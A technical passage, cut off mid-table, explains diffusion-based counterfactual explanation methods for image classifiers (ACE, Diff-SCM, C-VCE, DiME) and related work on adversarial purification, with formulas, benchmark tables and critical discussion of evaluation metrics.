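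In recent theory, the pull towards the manifold nevertheless dominates at low noise. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) gives the strength of this pull as the distance to the manifold divided by the noise variance, and shows that the terms for density and curvature stay bounded as the noise vanishes. In the two-pixel example, at noise level 0.01, a vertical offset of 0.01 produces a pull of 100, while a horizontal position of 1 produces a pull of 1.

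*When Scores Learn Geometry* (2025) concludes that a model recovers the data manifold before it learns anything about how densely the data fill it. Unless the model's score is very accurate, its samples can lie on the manifold but be distributed across it almost arbitrarily. The denoiser is therefore much more dependable for making a counterfactual look realistic than for avoiding a very rare combination of features.

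A trained network also makes errors, particularly on inputs unlike its training inputs, which were all real images mixed with Gaussian noise. In high dimensions, such noise varies little in length. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, its length is almost always close to 443 times the noise level. Strong guidance can make an image unlike any such mixture, and training does not determine what the network predicts for such an image.

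The denoiser's errors matter more when a push comes late, because fewer steps remain to correct it. Suppose the denoiser in the two-pixel example predicts only 90 per cent of the vertical noise. About 0.2 per cent of a vertical push at step 300 then remains in the finished image, compared with 1.3 per cent of a push at step 28 and 10 per cent of one just before the last step.

Guiding only the early denoising steps does not solve the problem. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *FiRe* that changes made at high noise are hard to confine to the relevant part of the image, while at low noise the image may no longer be able to change enough for the edit to be meaningful.

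### ACE, an attack through the denoiser

If denoising removes adversarial changes, then an attack that has to pass through it should produce visible ones. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, built a method on this idea, called ACE. It treats noising to step τ and denoising again as a filter F_τ in front of the target classifier f, and attacks the two together by minimising

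L_pred(f(F_τ(x′)), y) + λ_d D(x′, x)

The search starts from the factual image and normally runs for 50 rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Add fresh noise to x′, up to step τ.
2. Denoise it with the random sampler.
3. Give the filtered image to the target classifier and compute the loss.
4. Carry the gradient back through all the denoising steps to the pixels of x′, and update them with projected gradient descent, a standard attack.

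An adversarial pattern that the denoising filter erases cannot lower the loss, so the attack only works through changes that survive the filter. Backpropagating through the sampler is computationally demanding, so Jeanneret and colleagues use fewer denoising steps.

They also add little noise, so that the filter alone doesn't change the image's look or class. For CelebA they set τ to 5 out of 50 steps. If the schedule has the same shape as Ho's, ᾱ_τ is about 0.90 and the image is scaled by 0.95, compared with 0.63 at DiME's usual starting step. A filter this light removes less unrealistic detail, and the images the attack produces contain visible artefacts.

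ACE uses a second stage to keep hair and background from changing merely because the denoiser redrew them. It makes a mask of the pixels that the attack changed most, enlarges the mask slightly, and then noises and denoises the attacked image again. At each denoising step, it replaces everything outside the mask with the factual image at the same noise level. Jeanneret and colleagues took this technique from RePaint, a method for filling in missing parts of pictures.

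On the "smiling" label in CelebA, the complete ACE method flipped 99.86 per cent of predictions. With a distance penalty on absolute pixel differences, it reached an FID of 1.27, against 3.17 for DiME. This comparison favours ACE because FID compares the counterfactuals with the original images, and ACE copies most of its pixels from those originals. When the comparison uses a separate set of photographs, the gap narrows, with ACE at 3.97 and DiME at 4.89.

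Jeanneret and colleagues also tested the filter itself by denoising the attacked images again without a mask, first with the shortened sequence from the attack and then with all the denoising steps. The flip ratio fell from 99.97 to 93.37 per cent for smiles and from 99.77 to 93.50 per cent for age. They expected the drop, because the attack had optimised the images for the shortened sequence. It suggests that about 6 per cent of the changes relied on peculiarities of one sampler. The others still flipped the classification after a filter they had not been optimised for, which is better evidence that they follow the data than the original success rate.

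Photographs of animals were harder. Jeanneret and colleagues tried three pairs of ImageNet classes, using either absolute differences or Euclidean distance as the penalty. The respective flip ratios were 47 and 81 per cent for zebras and sorrel horses, 77 and 95 per cent for cheetahs and cougars, and 85 and 97 per cent for Egyptian and Persian cats. The classifier relied partly on context, and ACE also gave some of the zebras it turned into horses a stable-like background. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) extends the method to networks that predict a number instead of a class.

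Several of ACE's realistic edits did not turn the subject into a member of the target class. In driving scenes with the classes "forward" and "slow down", it put traffic-light colours on buildings. In portraits, it showed that the classifier associated high cheekbones and red cheeks with smiling. When Jeanneret and colleagues checked this on real people, the classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. A frown alone changed another person's label from "young" to "old". These are good explanations, since they led to correct predictions about the classifier's behaviour outside the data set. But an unsmiling face with high cheekbones is on the manifold as much as a smiling one is, so denoising does not favour moving from the first to the second.

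### Evidence from purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested the same filter more severely in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, using it to defend classifiers against adversarial examples. Their method, DiffPure, adds noise to every image and then denoises it before classification. They proved that the distributions of attacked and clean images grow steadily closer as noise is added. But too much noise destroys what the image shows, so the defence has to use a moderate amount.

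Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they allowed the attacker to change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. DiffPure reached 70.64 per cent, compared with 65.24 per cent for the best earlier defence that used the same kind of classifier and no extra training data. With a deterministic sampler, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 39.86 per cent.

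Much of this advantage came from randomness that made the defence hard to attack. An attacker needs the gradient through the whole denoising process, which takes a lot of memory to compute and changes with every draw of noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports that *ADBM* (2024) used full gradients averaged over many draws and measured a robust accuracy of 45.83 per cent. Liu and Wei also gave the attacker the exact noise the defence would use. In their tests on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 71.9 to 23.7 per cent. On ImageNet, with a smaller attack budget and approximate gradients, it fell from 63.7 to 29.5 per cent.

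Fixing the noise also let Liu and Wei measure how much of a small random perturbation survives. The table gives the length of the surviving change as a fraction of the perturbation's original length, next to the robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the noise.

| Noise added up to step | Surviving fraction, DDPM | Robust accuracy, DDPM | Surviving fraction, DDIM | Robust accuracy, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
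| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% | 0.641 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% | 0.364 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% | 0.281 | 10.9% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% | 0.241 | 15.6% |

More noise removes more of the perturbation, and DDIM removes less than DDPM at every noise level. The Gaussian example predicts both results. After noising, DDIM keeps the square root of the share that DDPM keeps, which is larger because the share is between 0 and 1. Liu and Wei also find, consistent with the example, that denoising compresses changes off the manifold and largely preserves changes along it.

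The results with known noise suggest that fixing the noise during a counterfactual search is risky. Liu and Wei optimised perturbations for two different noise draws, and the two had a correlation of only 0.08, so each was largely specific to its own draw. ACE draws new noise in every round, which should stop such perturbations from building up. However, the experiment with the full denoising sequence shows that drawing new noise does not prevent every kind of overfitting.

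Purification also does not bring an attacked image back to the original. Liu and Wei found that its average distance from the clean image grew from 1.08 to 3.64 with DDPM and to 2.81 with DDIM. This is acceptable in a defence if the label stays right, but not in a counterfactual method.

Researchers have since tried to make the noise more effective against attacks. In *NADD*, Nguyen and Ta (2026) add more noise and correct the result towards the input, and they report 44.23 per cent robust accuracy on ImageNet. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) concentrates the noise on the pixels that matter most to the classifier, because uniform noise strong enough to remove an attack also damages ordinary pixels.

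Denoising is least effective at removing perturbations that resemble natural variation. DiffBreak, an attack from 2025, uses smooth, low-frequency changes that keep the image perceptually close to the original. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard purification methods had a robust accuracy of 0.0 per cent against it on CIFAR-10. Natural images have most of their variance at low frequencies, so the filter formula predicts that changes there pass through almost intact. Nie and colleagues had already noted that their method could not defend against changes of colour. A counterfactual method can therefore return a faint shift in tint or shading that changes the classifier's prediction and survives denoising, but that a person comparing the two images does not notice.

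## Guidance by a classifier trained on noisy images

Denoising can only filter the classifier's gradient, so a counterfactual also depends on how good that gradient is. The most direct way to get a sensible gradient at a noisy image is to train the classifier on noisy images, as Dhariwal and Nichol did for ordinary image generation. Pedro Sanchez and Sotirios Tsaftaris applied this to counterfactuals in *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*. Their method, Diff-SCM, has the simplest guidance of the three approaches, but it can't explain a classifier someone else has already trained.

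### The guided step

DDIM inversion first turns the factual image into the noise image x_T. Each denoising step then shifts the predicted noise along the classifier's gradient,

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − s √(1−ᾱ_t) ∇ log p_φ(y | x_t)

and takes an ordinary DDIM step with the result. Here p_φ is the noise-aware classifier, y is the target class and s is the guidance scale. The shifted noise enters the DDIM step twice, once when the step subtracts noise to estimate the clean image and once when it adds noise back, so most of the shift cancels. At step 500 of Ho's schedule, guidance moves the clean estimate by about 3.3 s times the gradient, but moves x_{t−1} by only 0.005 s times the gradient. When the steps are small, the net shift is close to

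(β_t / 2) · s · ∇ log p_φ(y | x_t)

which is half the shift in the random sampler with variance β_t. No single step changes the image much, and Diff-SCM computes a fresh gradient at each of its 1,000 steps.

Sanchez and Tsaftaris call the classifier an anti-causal predictor. In their causal model the class causes the image, so a network that infers the class from the image works from effect to cause. Bayes' rule turns the gradient of this prediction into a step in the causal direction. Alone, the rule gives p(x | y), the distribution of images that occur with class y. An intervention in Pearl's sense gives p(x | do(y)), the distribution of images that would result from setting the class to y. The two are equal if nothing influences both the class and the image, which is an assumption built into a model with only these two variables. For larger causal graphs, Sanchez and Tsaftaris propose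 one classifier for every causal link and one diffusion model for every variable whose response is of interest, but they leave this to future work.

According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the result depends on the content that x_T keeps from the factual image and on the balance between the classifier and the denoiser, which s controls. Anti-causal guidance is still used for causal image generation, and *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) lists a more efficient version among its contributions.

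### What the classifier shares with the denoiser

Diff-SCM's denoiser is a U-Net. The first half of a U-Net, the encoder, shrinks the image in stages while computing more features at each position. The second half, the decoder, expands these features back to full size, and skip connections carry fine detail from the encoder to the decoder. Sanchez and Tsaftaris use only an encoder for the classifier, because a classifier doesn't have to output an image. They add a pooling layer, which merges the features from all positions into one list, and a linear layer, which turns the list into a score for each class.

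Both networks also take the noise step t as an input. Sine and cosine functions turn t into a vector, and each block uses this vector to compute a scale and an offset for its features. The classifier can therefore use fine stripes when there is little noise and broad shapes when there is a lot.

Sanchez and Tsaftaris write that they trained the classifier and the denoiser separately, although their phrase "the encoder of ε_θ" could suggest that the classifier reuses the denoiser's trained weights. The dimensions they list also rule out shared weights. On ImageNet, the denoiser has a base width of 256 channels and 554 million parameters, while the classifier has 128 channels and 54 million parameters. Layers of different widths have different numbers of weights, so the weights of one network would not fit the other. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, the classifier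 also has one more stage than the denoiser's encoder.

The two networks therefore share an architecture but no weights. Dhariwal and Nichol, whose ImageNet settings Sanchez and Tsaftaris reused, also built their classifier from the downsampling half of a U-Net. The image-generation library MMagic defines this kind of classifier as a separate "half UNet model".

Training the classifier takes much less compute than training the denoiser. On ImageNet, it took about 500,000 iterations, compared with about 2 million for the much larger denoiser. However, unlike the denoiser, the classifier needs a label for every training image.

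### Whose decision the counterfactual explains

Diff-SCM uses only its own classifier, which is trained on noisy images. If its counterfactual turns a horse into a zebra by adding stripes, the stripes are evidence of what that classifier learned. A hospital that wants to understand its pneumonia classifier would need a substitute for it trained on noisy images. Jeanneret and colleagues call this requirement a "substantial limitation" for counterfactual explanations.

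One could train the substitute on the original labels, but it would then be just another classifier for the same task. It would be better to copy the hospital's classifier f. Take a clean X-ray x_0, record the probability f_y(x_0) that f gives to class y, add noise to the X-ray, and train the substitute to predict the recorded probability from the noisy image. With enough data and capacity, the substitute learns

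p_φ(y | x_t) = E[ f_y(x_0) | x_t ]

This is the average of f's outputs over all the clean images that could have led to x_t. With exact gradients and a perfect denoiser, guidance at s = 1 starting from fresh noise would then produce realistic images in proportion to the probability of class y that f assigns them.

Even this ideal substitute could mislead. Suppose that f relies only on the hospital's text marker. At high noise the marker is unreadable, but the outline of diseased lungs may still be visible. Since images of sick patients usually have the marker, the lungs help to predict f's output, so the substitute's gradient will change them. The counterfactual may then show clear lungs and no marker, although removing the marker would have been enough to change f's output. A real substitute has further errors. If nearly every training image has both the marker and diseased lungs, or neither,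 a network can match f's outputs on the training data while relying on the lungs much more than f does.

Checking the finished counterfactual with f would show whether it flips f's prediction, but not which visible changes mattered. To find that out, one would have to undo the changes separately and classify each version, for example by putting the marker back while leaving the lungs clear. Sanchez and Tsaftaris didn't test substitutes, because they aimed to estimate causal effects rather than explain an existing model.

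### Results on handwritten digits

The numerical evidence for Diff-SCM comes from MNIST. Sanchez and Tsaftaris gave each test image a random digit other than its own as the target class, and compared Diff-SCM with two earlier methods. Van Looveren and Klaise's method guides the search with prototypes, which are typical examples of each class. The method of Schut and colleagues uses a classifier's gradients to make repeated adversarial updates meant to reduce the classifier's uncertainty. Lower values are better on all three measures, and the numbers in brackets are standard deviations.

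| Measure | Diff-SCM | Schut and colleagues | Van Looveren and Klaise |
|---|---|---|---|
| IM1 | 0.94 (0.02) | 1.05 (0.01) | 1.10 (0.03) |
| IM2 | 0.04 (0.00) | 0.10 (0.00) | 0.05 (0.00) |
| CLD | 1.08 (0.03) | 1.19 (0.01) | 1.25 (0.03) |

IM1 and IM2, which Van Looveren and Klaise introduced, use autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder reconstructs images well if they resemble its training images. Let A_y be an autoencoder trained only on the target class, A_0 one trained only on the factual class and A one trained on all classes. For a counterfactual x′, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

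IM1 = ‖x′ − A_y(x′)‖² / ‖x′ − A_0(x′)‖²

IM2 = ‖A_y(x′) − A(x′)‖² / ‖x′‖₁

IM1 measures whether the counterfactual looks more like the target class than the factual class, with values below 1 favouring the target class. IM2 is low if the target class's autoencoder and the general one reconstruct the image in the same way, which suggests a normal member of the target class. (In the appendix on Diff-SCM, the wording and the printed formulas disagree for both measures. The versions here follow the formula for IM1 and the wording for IM2.)

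Diff-SCM is the only one of the three methods with an average IM1 below 1. Its score is 0.94, so for a typical counterfactual, the target class's autoencoder has an error only about 6 per cent smaller than the factual class's. Sanchez and Tsaftaris don't report the score of real digits from the target class, which would show how low a good result should be. On IM2, Diff-SCM scores much better than Schut and colleagues' method but only 0.01 better than Van Looveren and Klaise's.

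Neither measure checks that the counterfactual stays close to the factual image. Sanchez and Tsaftaris therefore introduced a third, counterfactual latent divergence (CLD). A pixel-by-pixel distance seemed unsuitable to them because changing a digit can move many pixels while leaving the handwriting style alone. They trained a VAE on the digits, which describes each image by a Gaussian distribution over 20 latent numbers, and measured the distance between two images by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their Gaussians. Call the distance from the factual image to the counterfactual d. CLD compares d with the distances from the factual image to real images and computes two shares:

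- a, the share of target-class images that are no further away than d;
- b, the share of factual-class images that are at least as far away as d.

A small a means that the counterfactual is close to the factual image compared with most real members of the target class. A small b means that it has moved further than most images of the original class. The two aims conflict, and CLD combines them in a smooth version of the maximum:

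CLD = log(eᵃ + eᵇ)

The score ranges from 0.69, when both shares are 0, to 1.69, when both are 1. A method that returned the factual image unchanged would have a = 0 and b = 1 and would score 1.31. Van Looveren and Klaise's method is only slightly better, at 1.25. Diff-SCM scores 1.08, the same as a method for which both shares were 0.39.

CLD depends on the counterfactual only through d, so it measures how far the image has moved but not in which direction. If the target is a 3, an 8 gets the same score as a 3 at the same distance. Sanchez and Tsaftaris also don't report a flip ratio, so the comparison doesn't show how often any classifier, including Diff-SCM's own, assigns the counterfactuals to the target class.

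They used CLD to choose the guidance scale s. On MNIST, they varied s from 0 to 3 and found the lowest CLD at s = 0.7. CLD is high near s = 0, where the method reproduces the old digit, and near s = 3, where it keeps little of it. The best value is below s = 1, the value that follows from Bayes' rule. Dhariwal and Nichol, by contrast, needed s = 10 to generate convincing ImageNet images from fresh noise. A counterfactual has to keep most of an existing image, which favours weaker guidance, but the two data sets differ too much for a direct comparison.

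Sanchez and Tsaftaris chose s to minimise CLD, so Diff-SCM's lead over other methods on that measure is partly a result of tuning. They regard its good IM1 and IM2 scores at the same setting as support for CLD. These scores are also fairer evidence for Diff-SCM than its CLD score.

For ImageNet, Sanchez and Tsaftaris show example images but report no measurements. They explain that the two baselines can't produce counterfactuals for it, though a flip ratio or FID can be computed without a baseline. The examples show that the method can produce convincing edits of large photographs, but not how often it succeeds.

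### The confounding objection

Sanchez and Tsaftaris's own objection to a causal reading of Diff-SCM's images concerns a third variable z that influences both the class and the image, since the classifier's gradient changes z along with the class. Two formulas show how far this departs from a true intervention:

p(x | y) = Σ_z p(x | y, z) p(z | y)

p(x | do(y)) = Σ_z p(x | y, z) p(z)

Guidance produces images in which z takes the values that usually accompany class y, whereas intervening on y would leave z with its ordinary distribution. Suppose that half of all patients are sick, and that the hospital's marker is on 80 per cent of sick patients' X-rays and 20 per cent of healthy patients' X-rays. Of the images guided towards "healthy", 20 per cent will have the marker. If every patient became healthy but stayed at the same hospital, 50 per cent of the X-rays would have it, and each patient's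 counterfactual X-ray would have the marker if the original did and lack it otherwise.

Sanchez and Tsaftaris point out that Pearl's action step would not cut the link from z to the class, because information about z would still pass through the classifier's gradient. They leave a solution to future work.

The same edit can help explain the target classifier, but only if it comes from that classifier's use of the marker and not from a substitute's.

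### C-VCE, a classifier inside the denoiser

Later work coupled the classifier and the image generator more closely. Sanchez and Tsaftaris's group released code, vios-s' *Diff-SCM*, that implements the original method, classifier-free guidance, and the group's *What is Healthy?* (2022), on finding lesions in brain scans. According to the survey *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), *What is Healthy?* extends the original method by generating a healthy version of a patient's scan and mapping the disease from the differences between the two.

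In July 2026, Oueslati and colleagues published C-VCE, which puts the classifier inside the denoiser. It uses a concept bottleneck, a layer that describes the image by properties with names, such as "smiling" or "young", before the network goes on to its output. C-VCE works on images that the VAE of the image generator Stable Diffusion has compressed, so x_t below is a noisy compressed image. One use of the denoiser has four stages:

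1. The encoder turns x_t into an internal representation h and skip features.
2. A classifier head predicts the probability of each concept from h.
3. Another layer combines these probabilities with h into a new representation h′.
4. The decoder predicts the noise from h′ and the skip features.

To make a counterfactual, C-VCE replaces the predicted probabilities in stage 3 with a list of zeros and ones, c′, in which the chosen concept has its new value. In C-VCE, the classifier head and the denoiser share an encoder, including its weights, because Oueslati and colleagues trained them together on the sum of a noise-prediction loss and a concept-prediction loss. The head receives noisy images throughout training, which makes it noise-aware.

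Overwriting the concepts takes the place of a classifier's gradient, and classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect:

ε^(w) = (1 + w) ε_θ(x_t, t, c′) − w ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)

Here ∅ means that the denoiser uses its own predicted concepts. If these match c′, the two predictions are the same and the guidance disappears, so an image that already shows a clear smile gets no further push towards smiling. But c′ also sets the other concepts to exactly 0 or 1. If the head gives "young" a probability of 0.6 and c′ sets it to 1, guidance can make the person younger as well, much like the attribute amplification that Xia and colleagues found.

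C-VCE keeps the rest of the picture unchanged with a second noise prediction. Let x be the compressed factual image. The noise that would turn x into x_t is

ε_x = (x_t − √ᾱ_t x) / √(1−ᾱ_t)

With this prediction, the one-step clean estimate is exactly x. Oueslati and colleagues begin by adding ε_x to the guided prediction, as a soft pull towards the original, but note that near the end of denoising this term can force the image all the way back to x. They therefore use a mask M to choose between the two predictions at each position:

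ε̂ = M · ε^(w) + (1 − M) · ε_x

C-VCE computes the mask M from the gradient of the concept's probability with respect to the one-step clean estimate. It divides this gradient by its largest absolute value and sets M = 1 wherever the result exceeds 0.1. As printed, the rule excludes negative gradients, however large, so it freezes any position where the compressed value would have to fall to raise the probability. In the overview figure, the gradient comes from an external classifier, which conflicts with the claim that C-VCE has its classifier built in.

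Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE on CelebA with one other method, L-DVCE, a version of DVCE that works on compressed images. They chose each method's guidance setting by grid search, using w = 3 for C-VCE. The table gives the results for adding a smile. "Same identity" is the share of faces that a recognition network matches to the original, and "no face found" is the share in which a face detector fails, a sign of severe damage. The last column is a variant of FID meant to be more sensitive to local flaws.

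| Method | Mean absolute difference | Flip ratio | Same identity | No face found | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-DVCE | 0.0227 | 99.84% | 95.1% | 3.84% | 11.65 |
| C-VCE | 0.0156 | 97.88% | 94.5% | 2.44% | 11.42 |

C-VCE changes the image 31 per cent less than L-DVCE by absolute difference, but only 9 per cent less by Euclidean distance (0.0389 against 0.0428). Euclidean distance gives more weight to large changes, which suggests that C-VCE makes strong edits to a small area and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. It fails to flip the label in about 2.1 per cent of cases, compared with 0.2 per cent for L-DVCE. The gap in sFID is small at these settings, although L-DVCE often gave people glowing teeth. When Oueslati and colleagues strengthened L-DVCE's guidance until every label flipped, its sFID rose above 24. At high strengths, its images developed white patches and the faces became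 harder to recognise as the same people. C-VCE's images stayed realistic at its strongest setting.

Oueslati and colleagues also used both methods to try to add beards to women, a combination very rare in CelebA. L-DVCE flipped the external classifier's answer in 74.83 per cent of cases, often by visibly pasting on facial hair, while C-VCE flipped it in 1.27 per cent. If the target classifier would label a bearded woman as bearded, then a valid counterfactual exists and C-VCE fails to find it, though Oueslati and colleagues think it sensible that the method does not produce an unrealistic image. C-VCE still changed these pictures. The mean absolute difference was 0.0182, more than for the successful smiles, although the compression accounts for some of the change in both cases.

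Oueslati and colleagues write that the statistical biases and correlations in the training data drive C-VCE's edits. For instance, when they changed women into men, the method removed make-up but kept long hair, because CelebA contains men with long hair. A user can learn from such edits about CelebA and the model trained on it. The external classifier used to compute the flip ratio doesn't choose the concepts or supply the guidance. A high flip ratio therefore shows that this classifier recognises a generated smile, which it would do even if it normally relied on another feature that accompanies smiling, such as high cheekbones.

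C-VCE is thus best suited to explaining its own concept head, and this requires training the whole denoiser on images with concept labels. Oueslati and colleagues trained theirs for 300 epochs (passes through the data) and have so far tested the method only on faces. They note that generation is slow because it takes many denoising steps, and that C-VCE uses the same guidance weight for every image even though the best weight varies between images.

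## Guidance from clean images regenerated at every step

Unlike Diff-SCM and C-VCE, DiME takes its guidance from the unmodified target classifier, applied only to clean images. At every step of guided denoising, DiME copies the noisy image, removes all the noise from the copy and computes the classifier's gradient on the result. Jeanneret and colleagues found that this works well on portraits, but one counterfactual requires running the denoiser about 1,800 times.

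### The algorithm

Let x be the factual image, x_t the noisy image at step t, and x̃_t the clean image that DiME regenerates from x_t. The sampler has 200 steps, of which DiME uses the last 60:

1. Add noise to x up to step 60, which gives x_60. Take x itself as the first clean image, x̃_60.
2. At the clean image x̃_t, compute the gradients of a classification loss and a perceptual loss.
3. Use these gradients to guide one random denoising step from x_t to x_{t−1}.
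4. Copy x_{t−1} and denoise the copy completely, without guidance, to get the next clean image x̃_{t−1}.
5. Repeat from stage 2 until no noise is left. The result, x_0, is the counterfactual.

If the target classifier doesn't classify x_0 as the target class, DiME starts again with stronger guidance. DiME uses each regenerated copy only to compute gradients, then discards it.

The guided step draws x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with the usual covariance Σ and a shifted mean, μ − Σ g_t, where

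g_t = (1/√ᾱ_t) ∇ [λ_c L_class(x̃_t) + λ_p L_perc(x̃_t, x)] + η sign(x_t − x)

The gradient in the first term is taken with respect to the clean image x̃_t. L_perc compares the features that VGG19, a standard recognition network, computes for x̃_t and the factual image. The last term comes from a small penalty on absolute pixel differences between the noisy image and the factual one. Jeanneret and colleagues set λ_p to 30 and η to 0.05. They try λ_c = 8 first, then 10, then 15, and count the image as a failure if none of these flips the label.

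L_class is the negative of the target class's logit, the raw score that the classifier turns into a probability. Unlike the gradient of a log-probability, the gradient of a logit need not shrink towards zero as the probability approaches 1, so guidance can continue well after the predicted label has changed.

At the first step, the clean image is the factual image, so the perceptual loss is at its minimum and has no effect. Once the classifier's gradient has changed the image, the loss starts to pull it back toward the factual image.

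Because the unguided denoising is random, x̃_t is only one of many clean images that could come from x_t. Averaging the gradient over several of them would be more accurate but would multiply the computation. Jeanneret and colleagues use one per step and rely on the errors averaging out over successive steps. The target class's probability on the regenerated images rose on average, but it fluctuated for individual portraits until roughly step 20. In their examples, the regenerated images changed most around steps 48 and 36, as expected, because Σ and 1/√ᾱ_t are both larger when there is more noise. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) shows in a two-dimensional toy example that this randomness makes DiME take a less direct path to the target class than a method that uses the average clean image.

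### The gradient shortcut

Guidance needs the gradient with respect to the noisy image x_t, but the classifier and the perceptual network supply it with respect to the clean image x̃_t. The chain rule connects the two:

∇ L(x_t) = Jᵀ ∇ L(x̃_t)

J is the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every pixel value in x̃_t with respect to every pixel value in x_t. Generating x̃_t from x_t takes up to 59 uses of the denoiser, and exact backpropagation would have to store the intermediate results of all of them. Jeanneret and colleagues ruled this out because it would take too much memory.

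They use the mixing formula instead. With the regenerated image in the place of the clean one, it gives

x̃_t = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) ε) / √ᾱ_t

If ε stays fixed, each pixel value of x̃_t depends only on the same pixel value of x_t, and the derivative is 1/√ᾱ_t. The whole Jacobian shrinks to this one number:

∇ L(x_t) ≈ (1/√ᾱ_t) ∇ L(x̃_t)

If DiME's schedule has the same shape as Ho's, the factor is about 1.6 at step 60 and falls to 1 as the noise disappears. Jeanneret and colleagues justify the approximation by noting that the denoiser learns to reverse the noising process, so the two processes should relate noisy and clean images in similar ways.

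The shortcut holds ε fixed, which ignores the denoiser's response to changes in x_t. But ε is the noise that separates x_t from the regenerated image, so it changes when x_t changes. If someone adds an adversarial pattern to x_t, a good denoiser removes the pattern as noise, so ε changes and x̃_t stays the same. With ε fixed, the formula instead carries the whole pattern into x̃_t, enlarged by a factor of 1/√ᾱ_t.

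The Gaussian example used earlier to explain denoising gives the size of the error. If the data have variance S in some direction, the exact derivative in that direction is

(1/√ᾱ_t) · ᾱ_t S / (ᾱ_t S + 1 − ᾱ_t)

This is the shortcut's value multiplied by the share of an edit that survives noising and random denoising. At ᾱ_t = 0.396, roughly DiME's starting level, the shortcut gives 1.59 in every direction. The exact value is 0.63 for S = 1 and zero for S = 0, a direction in which real images never vary. Because the error differs between directions, changing λ_c cannot correct it. Exact backpropagation would remove the off-manifold part of the classifier's gradient before it reached the noisy image. DiME keeps that part at full strength and relies on the remaining denoising steps to remove it.

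In return, DiME needs little memory. Weng and colleagues measured about 1.6 gigabytes for DiME and 13.1 for ACE, which backpropagates through its few denoising steps. DiME's shortcut avoids backpropagating through the whole diffusion process. Weng and colleagues write that DiME has to do this, but their own memory measurements are consistent with the shortcut.

### Counting the denoiser calls

DiME takes 60 guided steps, each with one use of the denoiser. It needs no copy at step 60, where the factual image serves as the clean one. The copy of x_59 takes 59 uses, the copy of x_58 takes 58, and so on down to 1. The total for one attempt is

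60 + (59 + 58 + … + 1) = 60 × 61 / 2 = 1,830

This matches the figure of about 1,800 that Jeanneret and colleagues give and Oueslati and colleagues still cite in 2026. Unguided copies account for 97 per cent of the calls. The total grows with the square of the starting step, so starting at step 50 would need 1,275 calls and starting at step 70 would need 2,485.

An image that needs all three guidance strengths takes 5,490 calls, but few do. In a small validation sample, 80.1 per cent of images flipped at the lowest strength and 88.0 per cent at the middle one. The average image therefore needs 1.20 to 1.32 attempts, or roughly 2,200 to 2,400 calls.

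Weng and colleagues timed DiME on 1,000 CelebA portraits with a 16-gigabyte graphics card. It took 12 hours and 10 minutes, or about 44 seconds per image. Jeanneret and colleagues call this kind of delay undesirable for anyone who wants an explanation immediately. Later methods shorten it by replacing the regenerated image with a one-step estimate of the clean image.

### Results on portraits

Jeanneret and colleagues tested DiME on 128 by 128 pixel portraits from CelebA, using the labels "smiling" and "young". The classifier they explained was a DenseNet121, an ordinary image-recognition network. The target label for each counterfactual was the opposite of the classifier's prediction, so when the classifier had mislabeled a portrait, the target was the correct label.

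Jeanneret and colleagues mainly compared DiME with DiVE, the VAE-based method. DiVE's published results didn't include a flip ratio, so they ran it again and found that it flipped only 44.6 per cent of the "smiling" labels. The quality scores cover only successful counterfactuals, so a method that fails on difficult images is scored on the easy ones. They therefore also ran DiVE with 100 optimisation steps, which brought its flip ratio close to DiME's.

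The table gives the same-identity share, which was also used to assess C-VCE, and the mean number of attributes changed (MNAC). MNAC is the average number of CelebA's 40 attributes that differ between the two images, according to another network. A dash means no figure is available.

| Label | Method | Flip ratio | FID | Same identity | MNAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | DiVE, as published | 44.6% | 29.4 | 97.3% | – |
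| Smiling | DiVE, 100 steps | 92.0% | 36.8 | 73.4% | 4.63 |
| Smiling | DiME | 97.6% | 3.17 | 98.3% | 3.72 |
| Young | DiVE, as published | – | 33.8 | 98.2% | 4.58 |
| Young | DiVE, 100 steps | 93.4% | 39.9 | 52.2% | 4.27 |
| Young | DiME | 98.9% | 4.15 | 95.3% | 3.13 |

DiME scores worse than DiVE only on preserving identity for the "young" label, where DiVE's published result is 98.2 per cent. But when DiVE flips about as many labels as DiME, it preserves the person's identity in barely half the cases. Weng and colleagues later recomputed DiME's flip ratios as 97.2 and 99.0 per cent, close to the original figures.

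DiME's FID is eight to nine times lower than DiVE's published values. Jeanneret and colleagues attribute this to partial noising, which keeps the coarse content of the image. DiVE compresses the whole portrait into a short code, which loses unusual details. Comparison with the original photographs also lowers DiME's FID, as it does ACE's. In their paper on ACE, Jeanneret and colleagues report that DiME's FID for "young" rises from 4.15 to 5.89 against a separate set of photographs, but this increase is small compared with the gap between DiME and DiVE.

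DiME preserves identity slightly less well for "young" than for "smiling". Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifier's gradient for a smile is concentrated around the mouth, while signs of age are spread over the whole face. They haven't tested this explanation on other attributes.

### What happens without the regenerated images

Jeanneret and colleagues tested how much the regenerated images contribute with an ablation experiment, which changes one part of a method at a time. They compared DiME with four variants on a small random sample of portraits. The first computes the classifier's gradient at the noisy image. The second computes it at the original image at every step, so the gradient is clean but doesn't reflect changes already made. The third stops guiding as soon as the classifier assigns the regenerated image to the target class, and the fourth uses no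 guidance at all.

| Variant | Flip ratio | FID+ | Mean pixel difference | Mean probability of target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
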